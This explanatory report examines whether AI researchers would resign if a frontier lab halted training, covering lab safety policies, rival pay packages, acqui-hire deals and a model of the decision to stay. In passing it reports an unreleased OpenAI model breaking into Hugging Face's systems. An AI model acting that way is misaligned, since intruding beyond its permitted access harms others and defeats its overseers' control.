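# Would Researchers Leave an AI Lab That Halted Frontier Training?

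## What does it mean for a lab to halt, and whose departure would matter?

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models that are among the most capable in the world. Three of the best known are Anthropic (which makes Claude), OpenAI (ChatGPT) and Google DeepMind (Gemini). All three have published policies on the severe risks their models might pose, and some people worried about those risks want the labs to stop training stronger models until safety research catches up.

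One objection to a lab halting on its own is that it might lose the people who make it a frontier lab, possibly to competitors. Employees hold much of the know-how for training frontier models, they can resign, and competitors pay very well. The size of the risk depends on what kind of halt the lab makes and which people leave.

A halt would affect some stages of a lab's work more than others. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, a model learns from a huge body of text and other data on a very large cluster of chips. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks, and the training process strengthens behavior that scores well. Evaluators then test what the model can do and how it might go wrong, and after release other teams serve customers and watch for misuse. If the lab stopped training more capable models, the engineers who run the biggest pretraining and RL jobs would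 immediately lose their main work, while evaluators could keep testing the existing models and salespeople could keep selling them.

### Four things people call stopping

- An open-ended unilateral halt: one lab, alone, stops training more capable models and sets no restart date. "Halt" by itself means this kind below.
- A pause: a lab stops for days, weeks or months and expects to start again.
- Pacing: a lab slows the growth of its models' capabilities without stopping training.
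- A coordinated stop: several labs stop together, because they have agreed to or because governments require it.

These events would affect a researcher's decision to resign in very different ways. Under pacing, frontier training work continues. During a pause, it stops but resumes if the researcher waits. A coordinated stop ends it everywhere the agreement reaches, so there is less to leave for. Only a unilateral halt ends the work at the researcher's own lab while leaving it available at a competitor.

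Most public argument does not distinguish between the four definitions above. In August 2026 OpenAI slowed its work after one of its unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and a model in development, Astra, showed alarming hacking skills. Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model as It Detects Dark Signs*, used "halts" in the headline and "slowing down" in the summary. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in RL on its latest models meant for release. The company's largest planned RL run stayed on hold, with no date given, while smaller-scale training went on. By those definitions, this was a pause of part of the lab's training, not a halt.

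Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has distinguished between kinds of slowdown more carefully, though not always. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", and separated what Anthropic would do alone (give outside evaluators employee-like access) from what would need other companies or governments (limits on the rate of progress). Two months later, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) called "stopping or pausing AI development" infeasible and undesirable, without distinguishing short stops from long ones. That claim is about the whole field, but a parenthesis in the same sentence adds an exception for Anthropic alone, that "we would stop" if it ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

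### Whose departure would matter

A resignation can hurt the lab, by making it harder to restart training or keep its products competitive, and it can help a rival go faster. For a lab that halted for safety, speeding up a rival is arguably worse, because it works against the purpose of halting.

The few people who lead pretraining and large-scale infrastructure would matter most if they left. They decide how to scale a model up, and they keep an expensive run going when chips fail or training becomes unstable. Few people have done this work at the largest scale, so they would be hard to replace, and a halt would take that work away from them.

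The wider research staff includes people who work on RL methods, data, model design and efficiency, and much of their work needs only small experiments. A lab could let those experiments continue during a halt, as OpenAI let smaller-scale training continue in August. That would keep more researchers busy, but the lab would also keep learning how to build stronger models, and critics could fairly ask whether it had halted at all.

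Safety researchers, who study how models misbehave and how to prevent it, would have plenty to do during a halt, at least for a while. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) assigns safety work to every phase of a model's life: containing it during research, testing and monitoring it when the company's own staff use it, and guarding against misuse after release. Most of that work would continue for as long as the lab runs any models. Amodei's September essay describes today's models as "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how AI goes right and wrong.

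Yet Anthropic warns in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, that responsible developers who paused while others went ahead would lose their ability to do safety research. The two statements are consistent if they refer to pauses of different lengths. Amodei was imagining an extra year or two. After a much longer unilateral halt, other companies would have the models most worth studying. If a safety researcher then joined a rival to study its models, that might not be bad for the world, because the rival might become more careful.

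Product and commercial staff could keep selling the existing models until those models seemed outdated next to competitors'. If these people left, the lab would lose revenue, but a rival that hired them would learn little about training.

All of these groups include safety-minded staff, meaning employees for whom reducing the risks of AI is a main reason to work where they do. The term can include a pretraining lead and exclude a safety researcher who mostly enjoys the technical puzzles.

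Total headcount is a poor guide to the danger. Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic had recruited thousands of candidates since its founding, and most of them could leave without taking the ability to train a frontier model with them. The usual measures of staff turnover, attrition and retention, have the same weakness because they count every employee equally. Attrition is the share of staff who leave in a given period, so a lab with 2,000 employees that loses 160 in a year has attrition of 8%. The retention rate is the share still employed after a stated time, usually two years in this report. If a lab hired 100 people in January 2024 and 80 still worked there in January 2026, its two-year retention rate was 80%. If 20 people at the 2,000-person lab lead pretraining and ten of them resign, attrition rises by only half a percentage point, but the lab may no longer be able to train a frontier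 model.

An outside option is the best job or venture open to an employee elsewhere. For a pretraining lead it might be the same work at a rival for more money, and for an office manager a similar post at an ordinary software firm. Unvested equity is shares that an employee has been promised but forfeits by leaving too soon. Someone promised 4,000 shares in equal parts over four years gives up 3,000 by resigning after the first year. These shares give people less reason to stay when the share price falls, so if a halt frightened investors, employees would lose less money by leaving.

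### Two opposed predictions

One prediction is that a halt would empty the lab. Many of its researchers came to build the next model, and after a halt they could do that only elsewhere. Those with the best outside options would leave first. The rest would then have less reason to stay, since they would have lost colleagues they admire and might see their shares fall, so a few departures could lead to many more. Those who left would end up at labs that had not stopped, which are probably less careful. Anthropic makes a broader version of this argument in its policy, writing that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". That passage is about models, not staff, but researchers moving to less careful labs is one way this could happen.

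The opposite prediction is that a halt would keep the people who care most about safety and attract more of them. Amodei has described a similar mechanism, saying that many recruits joined Anthropic because of "some responsible or positive practice". Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and says that once a few have done so, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. If a practice that takes fairly little sacrifice can win recruits, a halt ought to win more, because it is about the greatest sacrifice a lab could make to prove its sincerity. It might also attract people who now refuse to work at any frontier lab. Some people do want a lab to halt. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued that Anthropic should stop scaling and put its effort into campaigning for a pause, in an exchange reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible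 Scaling Policy v3* (2026).

Amodei's testimony only partly supports this prediction. As Anthropic's chief executive, he has a stake in the story, and the company was training ever stronger models the whole time. Recruits who admired its practices may have liked working at the frontier just as much. Amodei also thinks stopping is undesirable, and he does not extend the argument to a halt.

Both predictions could be right about different people. A lab might lose half its pretraining leads in a few months while applications from safety researchers doubled. The main disagreement is about how many people are both hard to replace and safety-minded, and whether they would stay at a lab that had no large models to train.

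### Would anyone believe a promise to stop?

Whether researchers would leave matters even before a halt, because a lab's promise to stop is believable only if the lab would still choose to keep it when the time came. Executives who expect a halt to drive away their best people have a strong reason to decide that the conditions for stopping have not quite been met. Rivals and governments can foresee this too, and will trust the promise less. But if many staff would resign over a broken promise, the lab has a stronger reason to keep it, and outsiders have more reason to trust it.

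Of the three labs, OpenAI has used the plainest words. The April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework* defines a "Critical" level of capability in three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. If a model reaches that level, OpenAI is to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a matching standard. This is closer to a conditional pause, and OpenAI itself judges when it has met the condition. If another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may also lower its own requirements, provided that it says so publicly, does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and stays more protective than the other developer.

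The clause came up for use in 2026. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra. It paused the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls and let the rest continue. By August 18, OpenAI was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), and on September 1 it confirmed the Critical rating in *Path to Astra* (2026). Reasonable people could disagree about whether the new controls count as the safeguards the clause demanded, and so about whether OpenAI kept its word, but a written instruction to halt led to a partial pause.

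Google DeepMind puts most of its conditions on release. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) requires safeguards against misuse before the company offers a dangerous model to outsiders, but not before it develops the model further. Further development does require adequate security for the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, but the company may judge its security adequate if it matches what protects similar models. The framework also states that some measures reduce the risk to society only if all relevant organizations provide similar protection.

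GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026) recounts that the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. Anthropic replaced that commitment in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) cites an executive's explanation that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The original commitment was perhaps never as firm as it sounded. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), an Effective Altruism Forum post whose author was speaking personally and not for Anthropic, points out that the company could always revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if other developers made no similar commitments.

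In the current version, in force since July 2026, Anthropic states flatly that it cannot commit to its own industry-wide recommendations unilaterally. It remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, and says it would "strongly consider" doing so to make its models safer. It binds itself to delay development in only two situations, both limited to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace its entire research staff at a competitive cost or double the pace of AI progress. The first is when competitors with such models have strong safety measures that Anthropic has yet to match. The second is when Anthropic is clearly ahead, in which case it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.

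Under that last condition, if researchers left during the delay and helped a rival catch up, Anthropic's lead would shrink and its obligation to keep waiting would weaken.

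## What would rivals offer a halted lab's researchers?

Rivals could start calling a halted lab's staff on the day of the announcement, and the competition for AI researchers from 2024 to 2026 gives a fair idea of what they would pay. Large technology companies recruited researchers individually, with a few offers worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and also paid startups to let them hire much of a technical team at once. None of these researchers were leaving a lab that had halted for safety, so these cases are better evidence of how much rivals would offer than of how many people would accept.

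### Meta's offers in the summer of 2025

Meta made the most conspicuous offers because it was behind. Its Llama 4 models had met a tepid reception in spring 2025, and Fortune (2025) described the recruitment drive as an attempt to catch up with OpenAI, Google and the Chinese lab DeepSeek. *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay* recounts that in June 2025 Meta invested $14.3 billion in Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, to bring over Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang, and members of his team. Wang became head of Meta's new superintelligence lab. Meta also got a 49% stake in Scale, so the $14.3 billion did not pay only for people. Scale continued under a new chief executive, but some of its biggest customers competed with Meta and pulled back, and within about a month Scale had cut roughly 14% of its staff.

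The most famous figure from that summer, the $100 million signing bonus, came from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who said on a podcast in mid-June that Meta had made "giant offers to a lot of people in our team". He added that none of OpenAI's best people had accepted so far, according to Quartz's *Sam Altman says Meta is dangling $100 million signing bonuses*.

Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, disputed the description, telling employees that the company had offered some new hires $100 million as total compensation, not as a signing bonus. Entrepreneur's *Meta’s Chief Technology Officer Says Sam Altman Is ‘Being Dishonest’* reports that Bosworth attributed OpenAI's success in retaining staff to Altman's counter-offers. Lucas Beyer, who had just moved to Meta from OpenAI's Zurich office with two colleagues, wrote that none of them had received such a bonus and called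 the story "fake news".

WIRED then reported that Meta was offering up to $300 million over four years, with more than $100 million in total pay in the first year, and that at least ten people at OpenAI had received such offers. Siegler had guessed in *Meta's 'Godfather' Offer* that the signing bonuses were exaggerated but the overall packages were real, and took WIRED's report as a sign that the truth was closer to the exaggerations. *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里* (宁明亮Seerning, 2026), an essay on the Chinese business site Huxiu, includes two more accounts. Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, confirmed that the offers were real and called them cheap compared with the value such people create. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, denied that anyone had received a $100 million signing bonus and said the figure combined many different things.

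Altman had reason to make Meta's offers sound absurd, and Meta had reason to keep its existing engineers from thinking that new colleagues were getting $100 million just for joining. But they mostly disagreed about the form of the payment, since Meta itself said it had offered some recruits $100 million. The form matters because a signing bonus rewards someone for moving, while a four-year package mostly rewards them for staying and loses value if Meta's shares fall.

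Reporters identified the recipients of a few packages. Bloomberg reported that Meta had agreed to pay Ruoming Pang, who had led work on large models at Apple, $200 million over several years, more than Apple paid anyone except its chief executive. Kanchwala (2025), in *Meta Offers ₹2,182 Crore To 24-Year-Old AI Genius*, relays a New York Times report that Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, turned down about $125 million from Meta, then met its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and received an offer of about $250 million over four years. Storyboard18 describes that package as a mix of stock and cash, with up to $100 million of it in the first year. The reports relied on unnamed sources and did not specify how much of the pay was stock.

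The largest reported offer went to Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of Thinking Machines Lab, a startup led by OpenAI's former technology chief, Mira Murati. The Wall Street Journal's *Thanks for Your $1 Billion Job Offer, Mark Zuckerberg. I'm Gonna Pass* reports that Zuckerberg first tried to buy the company and, when Murati refused, approached more than a dozen of its roughly 50 employees. Tulloch's package could have been worth as much as $1.5 billion over at least six years, but only with top bonuses and extraordinary growth in Meta's share price. Stone called the description "inaccurate and ridiculous" and said that any package depended on the stock rising.

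So the $1.5 billion figure was a maximum, and it was disputed. Tulloch rejected the offer, then joined Meta a few months later on terms that NewsNation's *Meta hires AI researcher after earlier $1.5B offer was rejected, disputed* could not establish. TNW's *Andrew Tulloch, Meta’s star AI recruit, is leaving*, from September 2026, says the sum had still not been disclosed and cites reports that he was moving to Anthropic.

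In 2025 one company seems to have offered perhaps a few dozen people between $100 million and $300 million each, spread over about four years and partly in shares. Any halted lab would have to assume that its pretraining leads could get similar offers.

### What the same people earn if they stay

Those packages are far above ordinary pay at the same companies. US employers must declare base salaries when they sponsor foreign workers, and the filings are public. Entrepreneur's *Here’s How Much Meta Pays Employees* cites a review of more than 5,000 such records, in which most Meta staff had base salaries between $150,000 and $250,000 and the best-paid software engineer earned $450,000. Ellis' *Anthropic, PBC H1B Salaries* (2026) gives a 2025 median of $315,000 and a maximum of $600,000 for Anthropic's "member of technical staff", a title that covers much of its research and engineering.

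Base salary leaves out shares, which are usually the larger part of pay at the labs. Shibu, in *Meta Is Trying to Poach OpenAI Employees With ‘Giant’ $100 Million Offers*, cites an average of $1.13 million a year for OpenAI employees from the pay-comparison site Levels.fyi. That is probably too low. Fortune (2026), drawing on the Wall Street Journal, reports that stock pay alone averaged $1.5 million across OpenAI's roughly 4,000 staff in 2025. The Journal's number came from financial data shown to investors, while Levels.fyi relies on voluntary submissions from employees. The Decoder's *OpenAI's stock compensation averages $1.5 million per employee* puts that average at about 34 times what large technology companies typically paid before they went public, and total stock pay at 46% of OpenAI's revenue.

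A package like those WIRED described, worth $300 million over four years, comes to $75 million a year, or 50 times the average OpenAI stock award. But that average covers 4,000 people, including recruiters and office managers, and the best researchers at OpenAI were certainly earning much more than $1.5 million before Meta tried to recruit them.

Pay has risen a great deal since. By June 2026, Anthropic's visa filings included two base salaries of $1.12 million and $1.38 million, according to Shopifreaks' *Anthropic is quietly minting millionaires, with base salaries hitting $1.38M* (2026), citing Business Insider. The job title does not show whether these went to researchers or executives. TNW reported in August that Anthropic paid the highest salaries in the industry.

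On November 19, 2026, Anthropic sold shares to the public at $83 each, which gave its employees' equity a market price. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee*, values that equity at about $232 billion, or an average of roughly $44 million across 5,300 employees. At least 400 early hires hold $100 million or more.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026) explains how to reach the average, and why it describes no actual person. The company's prospectus lists two pools of awards:

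- About 1.77 billion options, which are rights to buy a share at a fixed price. The average fixed price is $2.91, so at $83 each option is worth about $80 before tax.
- About 1.03 billion restricted stock units, which are promised shares. All of those in this count were still unvested when trading began.

Multiplying the 2.8 billion awards by $83 and dividing by the number of staff gives an average of $43.9 million each. The prospectus does not show how the awards are distributed, but early employees surely hold most of them.

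The unvested units are more useful than the headline figure for predicting who might leave. At $83 each, they are worth about $85 billion, or $16 million per employee. Some of the options are presumably unvested too, so the average loss from leaving would be larger. To make up for it, a rival would have to offer the average Anthropic employee at least $16 million, or $4 million a year over four years. In 2025 that would have been an extraordinary offer to anyone but a star, though it is about a twentieth of the largest package WIRED described.

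The sum could be several times larger for the people a rival would most want. But the longest-serving employees can usually keep most of their shares if they leave. Anthropic has also begun to let staff sell shares. According to Fore, employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their stock on the first day of trading, and another 35% becomes eligible after the company reports its 2026 results. From some time in 2027, many of the people who know how to train Claude will be able to live without a salary, so matching pay would do little to keep them, and a rival's money might do little to attract them.

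### Why a few hundred people cost so much

Rivals bid so high because few people have the relevant experience. Fortune (2026) describes the fiercest competition as being over fewer than 1,000 research scientists who can build the most advanced language models. A recruiter quoted in *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂*, on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, estimated that about 200 people in China can lead large-scale pretraining.

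The same article reports that a few people on each Chinese company's model team earn more than 100 million yuan a year, about $14 million. Large companies each have some 10 to 20 people earning above 10 million yuan. Ordinary algorithm researchers earn 2 to 3 million yuan, roughly $280,000 to $420,000; a year earlier they would have accepted a little over 1 million. ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026) puts the top packages much lower, at 20 million yuan. Both accounts rely largely on recruiters and trade press, so the exact top pay is uncertain, but in both, most of the money goes to very few people.

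Seerning offers a theory of how buyers arrive at these prices. A frontier training run costs upward of $100 million, and a researcher who improves the training strategy may save tens of millions in computing. The buyer is paying to reduce the risk of expensive mistakes, and it also bids according to how much it would lose if a competitor hired the researcher. On this theory, buyers pay the premium for work on the current bottleneck, so a researcher's price can fall when the bottleneck moves, even if their skills have not changed.

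When Meta hired from OpenAI, it gained a researcher and also weakened a competitor. Hiring from a lab that had stopped training would bring only the first benefit. But the remaining labs would still be competing with each other, so each would want to keep the halted lab's researchers from joining another. Dozens of experienced researchers entering the market in the same month might lower the offers, but probably not by much, given how much money the rivals have.

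Suppose the halted lab had 20 pretraining leads and one rival offered each of them $300 million over four years. The bill would be $6 billion, or $1.5 billion a year. Seerning notes that the four largest cloud companies planned to spend more than $700 billion on data centers and AI chips in 2026. The annual bill would be about 0.2% of that. A company with very expensive chips and too few people who know how to use them well might consider it a bargain.

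Rivals' offers could also shrink. Seerning points out that Amazon's capital spending is about to exceed the cash its operations bring in, and argues that pay will fall if investment slows and borrowing becomes harder. Someone who left a halted lab during a slump in AI investment would get a weaker offer than someone who left in 2026. A slump would probably also hurt the lab's own shares, so it is hard to say whether it would make researchers more or less likely to leave.

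Ordinary researchers at a halted lab would not get the pay packages that made headlines at Meta, but they would still have plenty of offers. Fortune quotes Tim Tully of the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures as saying that stock grants at a startup around its fourth funding round can run from $2 million to $4 million. That is generous by normal standards, but it would be a pay cut for many Anthropic employees in late 2026.

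A lead who wanted to keep training large models could also raise money and start a company. According to the 华尔街见闻 article, Liu Yu, a former research director at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, had run training on more than 4,000 chips. When Liu left to found a company, so many investors turned up that Liu refused to see most of them. Tulloch had also left OpenAI to co-found Thinking Machines. According to TNW, Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, left in August 2026 to start a company with three other senior researchers. A startup may appeal more to someone with moral objections to a rival lab, though a new company would struggle to pay for frontier-scale training.

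### How to buy a team and leave the company behind

Offers to individuals can add up to a team. ChinaTechNews, citing earlier Chinese reporting, says that nearly 70 technical specialists left Seed, the unit that builds the main models at TikTok's owner, ByteDance, within a year. About 30 of them joined one competitor, Tencent, including an infrastructure specialist and a research lead who now heads Tencent's work on models that handle images as well as text. Storyboard18 reports that some of the researchers on Meta's list formed chat groups to compare offers and plan their negotiations, so a rival that approached one was in effect approaching several.

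Large companies also found a faster method. An acqui-hire is a deal made mainly to obtain a company's staff. In the older version the buyer purchased the whole startup and often closed its product. In the version that spread through AI from 2024, sometimes called a reverse acqui-hire, the buyer never owns the startup at all. It usually works like this:

1. The buyer and the startup's leaders agree on who will move. Those people resign and sign ordinary employment contracts with the buyer.
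2. The buyer pays the startup a large fee for a license to its technology. The license is non-exclusive, meaning that the startup can go on using the technology and can license it to others. The buyer may also pay for a promise not to sue over the hiring.
3. The startup passes much of the money to its investors, who might otherwise object to losing the team they had funded.
4. The startup continues as a separate company, with a new chief executive and whoever was not chosen.

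Hiring a startup's staff and licensing its technology appeals to companies mainly because it is faster than buying the startup. US law requires companies to notify the government of large purchases of shares or assets and then wait, usually for 30 days, before completing them. Job contracts and a non-exclusive license generally do not trigger that rule. The hiring company also avoids taking on the startup's debts, lawsuits and unwanted staff.

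The five best-known cases look like this. The prices are those in press reports at the time.

| Startup and buyer | Price | Who moved | What was left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection and Microsoft, March 2024 | About $650 million | Co-founders Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan and most of about 70 staff | A small company that turned from its chatbot, Pi, to selling AI to businesses |
| Adept and Amazon, June 2024 | About $330 million | Chief executive David Luan and most of about 100 staff | A small team working on software agents |
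| Character.AI and Google, August 2024 | About $2.7 billion | Co-founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas and about 30 of 130 staff | A popular chatbot app, increasingly built on other developers' models |
| Windsurf and Google, July 2025 | About $2.4 billion | Chief executive Varun Mohan, co-founder Douglas Chen and about 40 researchers and engineers | About 250 staff and a coding product, which the startup Cognition bought three days later |
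| Groq and Nvidia, December 2025 | About $20 billion | Founder Jonathan Ross, president Sunny Madra and reportedly about 90% of staff | A cloud service for running AI models, under the former finance chief |

Inflection is the closest match to a frontier lab, since it trained its own large models from scratch. Microsoft reportedly paid about $620 million for the license and $30 million for the promise not to sue. Inflection's investors got back somewhat more than they put in. Microsoft got a team, including its leaders, that had already built large models together, and put Suleyman in charge of its consumer AI business.

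Character.AI's case shows that a buyer may need only a small share of a lab's staff. Google took fewer than a quarter of the employees, but they included many of the people who trained Character.AI's models, as well as Shazeer, who had helped invent the design behind modern language models while at Google, before leaving in 2021. Character.AI kept its app's users and most of its employees but largely gave up training big models of its own.

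After a planned $3 billion sale of Windsurf to OpenAI fell through, Google hired the company's leaders on a Friday. The remaining staff did not know what their shares would be worth until Monday, when Cognition bought the company and promised that every employee would share in the proceeds. Seerning warns that ordinary employees' options can end up worthless in deals like Google's. Staff at a halted lab who think their leaders might be negotiating such a deal therefore have a reason to leave first.

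Competition authorities noticed these arrangements quickly but did little to stop them. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority decided that hiring a team along with its know-how could count as a merger, but it cleared the Inflection deal in September 2024 because Inflection was too weak a competitor for its loss to matter much. The European Commission took a similar view of the law, but it dropped the case after the national authorities that had asked for a review withdrew their requests. Germany's cartel office concluded that it could review such deals, but not this one, because Inflection had too little business in Germany.

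In the United States, the press reported that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was investigating whether Microsoft had structured the Inflection deal to avoid review, and that it had informally questioned Amazon about Adept. In May 2025 the press reported that the Justice Department was looking at Google's arrangement with Character.AI. Google did the Windsurf deal two months later, so the scrutiny cannot have deterred it much. In January 2026, a few weeks after the Groq deal, the FTC's chairman said the agency would examine whether companies were using such arrangements to escape merger review. By then no authority had blocked or reversed any of the five deals.

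A rival that hired most of the pretraining staff of Anthropic or OpenAI would face a harder merger review. The British authority cleared the Inflection deal because Inflection was small, and that reasoning would not apply to one of the world's three best-known labs. But merger law offers a lab little protection against a rival that makes 20 separate job offers.

### How a halted lab would differ from these companies

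Most of the startups in the table had trouble paying for what they wanted to do, an immediate problem that a large company's chips and money could solve for their founders. Inflection had raised $1.3 billion in 2023 and still had no obvious way to earn back the cost of training ever larger models. Adept said that staying independent would have meant spending much of its time raising money. Character.AI had millions of users, but most of them did not pay. Windsurf's sale had just collapsed.

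A leading lab would still have the money to pay its researchers when it halted. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that before Anthropic sold shares to the public, it had raised $141 billion, still had $131 billion of it, and took in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent in the first half of 2026. A company like that can go on paying people for years without training anything new. A long halt would be harder because Anthropic has also committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing. It could use much of that capacity to serve existing models, but only for as long as customers still wanted them.

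Money does not always keep a team together, however. Groq had raised $750 million at a valuation of about $6.9 billion only three months before Nvidia paid nearly three times that valuation. Thinking Machines had raised about $2 billion when Zuckerberg tried to recruit its employees, and at first everyone he approached stayed. Tulloch then left for "personal reasons", according to a company spokesperson's account relayed by Reuters. In spring 2026, less than a year after Zuckerberg's approach, Meta hired five of the company's founding members, by TNW's count. A halted lab that kept everyone through the first month could still lose people later.

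The deals in the table also needed the startup's agreement, which a lab that had halted for safety would be unlikely to give, since the license would help a rival's training. Investors might press for a sale if the halt went on and their shares lost value. At Anthropic they would probably fail because, as Mowshowitz reads the filing, the founders will largely control the company through a special class of share. So a rival would more likely approach the staff directly, as Meta did at Thinking Machines after Murati refused to sell. It might hire a leader first and then the people who had worked for that leader. The rival would get the researchers without a license or a promise not to sue.

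Employees' shares are a weaker point, because their price depends on what investors expect of future models. Mowshowitz notes that the filing presents AI that helps build better AI as the core of the business plan, and warns that Anthropic will lose to rivals without it. Investors who took that warning seriously would sell on news of an open-ended halt. If the price fell by half from $83, the average employee's restricted units would be worth about $8 million instead of $16 million. A rival could then spend half as much to compensate people for the units they gave up by leaving.

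The same fall would hurt option holders less. Someone who can buy a share for $2.91 would still make more than $38 on it at half the offer price. Employees who joined early, when the fixed price was low, would still be rich after almost any plausible drop. Recent hires, whose awards are mostly restricted units granted at high valuations, would lose a larger share of what they had expected to earn. Some of them came from rival labs and could presumably go back.

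How much of this money would be on offer depends on which other companies had also stopped. In August 2026, while OpenAI was slowing its training, Zuckerberg published an essay arguing that the real danger was concentrating superintelligent AI in a few companies. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* (2026) described this as close to the opposite case. If OpenAI's slowdown had become an open-ended halt, at least one very rich company, Meta, would probably have been hiring.

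## What makes researchers stay or leave?

Rivals' offers are one side of a researcher's decision. On the other side is everything the researcher would give up by leaving, and a halt would change much of it. The choice fits in a simple inequality. A researcher leaves when:

*rival's pay + value of the work there > unvested equity + value of the work, colleagues and mission at the current lab*

All of these are in dollars and cover the same period, say four years. Unvested equity counts at its expected value, which is the average of the prices the researcher thinks possible, weighted by their likelihood. Colleagues or a mission can be given a dollar value by asking how far a rival would have to raise its offer before the researcher would only just accept. Shares the researcher already owns appear on neither side, because the researcher keeps them after leaving. For simplicity, the inequality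 also ignores salary at the current lab, which for the most sought-after people is small next to their shares.

Suppose a researcher has $30 million in unvested shares and a rival offers $40 million. Moving would pay $10 million more, so the researcher will stay only if the non-money reasons for staying outweigh those for leaving by at least $10 million. Then the lab halts, and the expected value of its shares falls by 30%. The unvested shares are now worth $21 million, so the same $40 million offer pays $19 million more, and that margin must be at least $19 million.

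Now imagine three people with that same equity and offer, who all valued their non-money reasons at $15 million before the halt. All of them would have stayed. After the halt:

- A pretraining lead who had valued access to large training runs at $10 million has only $5 million of reasons left, and leaves.
- An efficiency researcher who can carry on with small experiments still has $15 million of reasons. That is no longer enough, but a bonus of a little over $4 million for staying would close the gap.
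- A safety-minded researcher, who would pay $8 million to work at a lab that had halted, now has $23 million of reasons and stays.

The required sum rose by $9 million because the researchers had $30 million in unvested shares, which fell 30%. Someone with $1 million unvested would lose only $300,000 in the same fall. A falling share price therefore reduces the incentive to stay most for people with large unvested holdings, who are often the people rivals want to hire.

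The dollar values also depend on how rich the person is. A researcher who already owns $100 million in shares probably cares much less about another $19 million than a recent graduate would, so it would take a larger offer to outweigh the same loyalty.

### Which terms would a halt change?

A halt would lower the expected value of the lab's shares and end the large runs that pretraining leads work on, while doing the same work at a rival lab would be as attractive as before.

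Most technical staff can use models that nobody outside their lab has, and a halt would also slowly take away that benefit. *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs* (Frazier, 2026) describes lab staff as working with models months ahead of the public frontier. At OpenAI, the median researcher's AI agents do the equivalent of 3.1 days of work for each day of human labor. A halted lab's internal models would stop improving, and within a year or so its staff might be using weaker tools than a rival's customers. *Inside the Great AI Talent Auction* (Woo) quotes the question "Why would you go to a less advanced lab just for money?" That attitude now helps the leading labs keep people, but it would help rivals recruit from a lab that had halted for long enough.

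A halted lab could let its safety researchers publish more, since it would have little reason to hold back their work. It might not give its pretraining leads the same freedom, because publishing better ways to train large models would speed up the companies it hoped would slow down. The leads would also have fewer big projects to run, and a rival or a new startup could offer them a team.

A halt could encourage researchers who call themselves mission-driven to stay or to leave, depending on why they joined. Someone who joined to reduce the risks of AI might be proud of the halt, while someone who thinks a careful lab ought to be at the frontier might conclude that the lab had given up on its mission.

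Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) reports that some researchers think the period in which their expertise earns a premium is getting shorter, because AI systems may automate more of the work of building AI. A researcher who expects that period to end in three years would see a one-year halt as losing a third of the most valuable part of their career.

### Scientists who accept lower pay

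Economists have fairly carefully measured the trade-off between pay and the freedom to do and publish science. In a 2004 study of postdoctoral biologists, many of whom had several job offers, the economist Scott Stern compared the offers each person received and found that jobs with more of this freedom paid less. The result held when he looked only at offers from employers other than universities.

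Stern's finding depended on comparing offers made to the same person. The trade-off between pay and freedom is hard to see across different people, because the strongest scientists tend to get more of both. Comparing pay across AI labs has the same problem. If a famous researcher at Anthropic earns more than an ordinary one at Google, that doesn't show how much pay either would give up for Anthropic's mission. Nobody seems to have collected rival offers to the same AI researchers, as Stern did for biologists.

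Averages also hide large differences between people. In *The Price of Silence*, Sauermann and Roach asked 1,400 junior life scientists for the lowest salary they would accept at firms that differed only in how much they let scientists publish. The extra pay the scientists wanted for giving up publishing varied widely. A significant share seemed to care little about publishing, and some saw it as a burden. More able scientists wanted more money to give it up because they valued it more. The jobs were hypothetical, so this is weaker evidence than Stern's data on real offers. Sauermann and Roach also surveyed more than 1,900 science and engineering PhD candidates in *Not all scientists pay to be scientists* (2014) and found that some were unwilling to give up publishing.

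Suppose a researcher at an AI lab would accept a quarter less pay for the freedom to publish. Someone receiving OpenAI's 2025 average of $1.5 million a year in shares would give up $1.5 million over four years, far less than the $10 million or $19 million in the example. Someone with a $300 million package would give up $75 million. These estimates depend heavily on whether people would give up a fixed share of their pay or a fixed sum, and studies of scientists on ordinary salaries can't show which.

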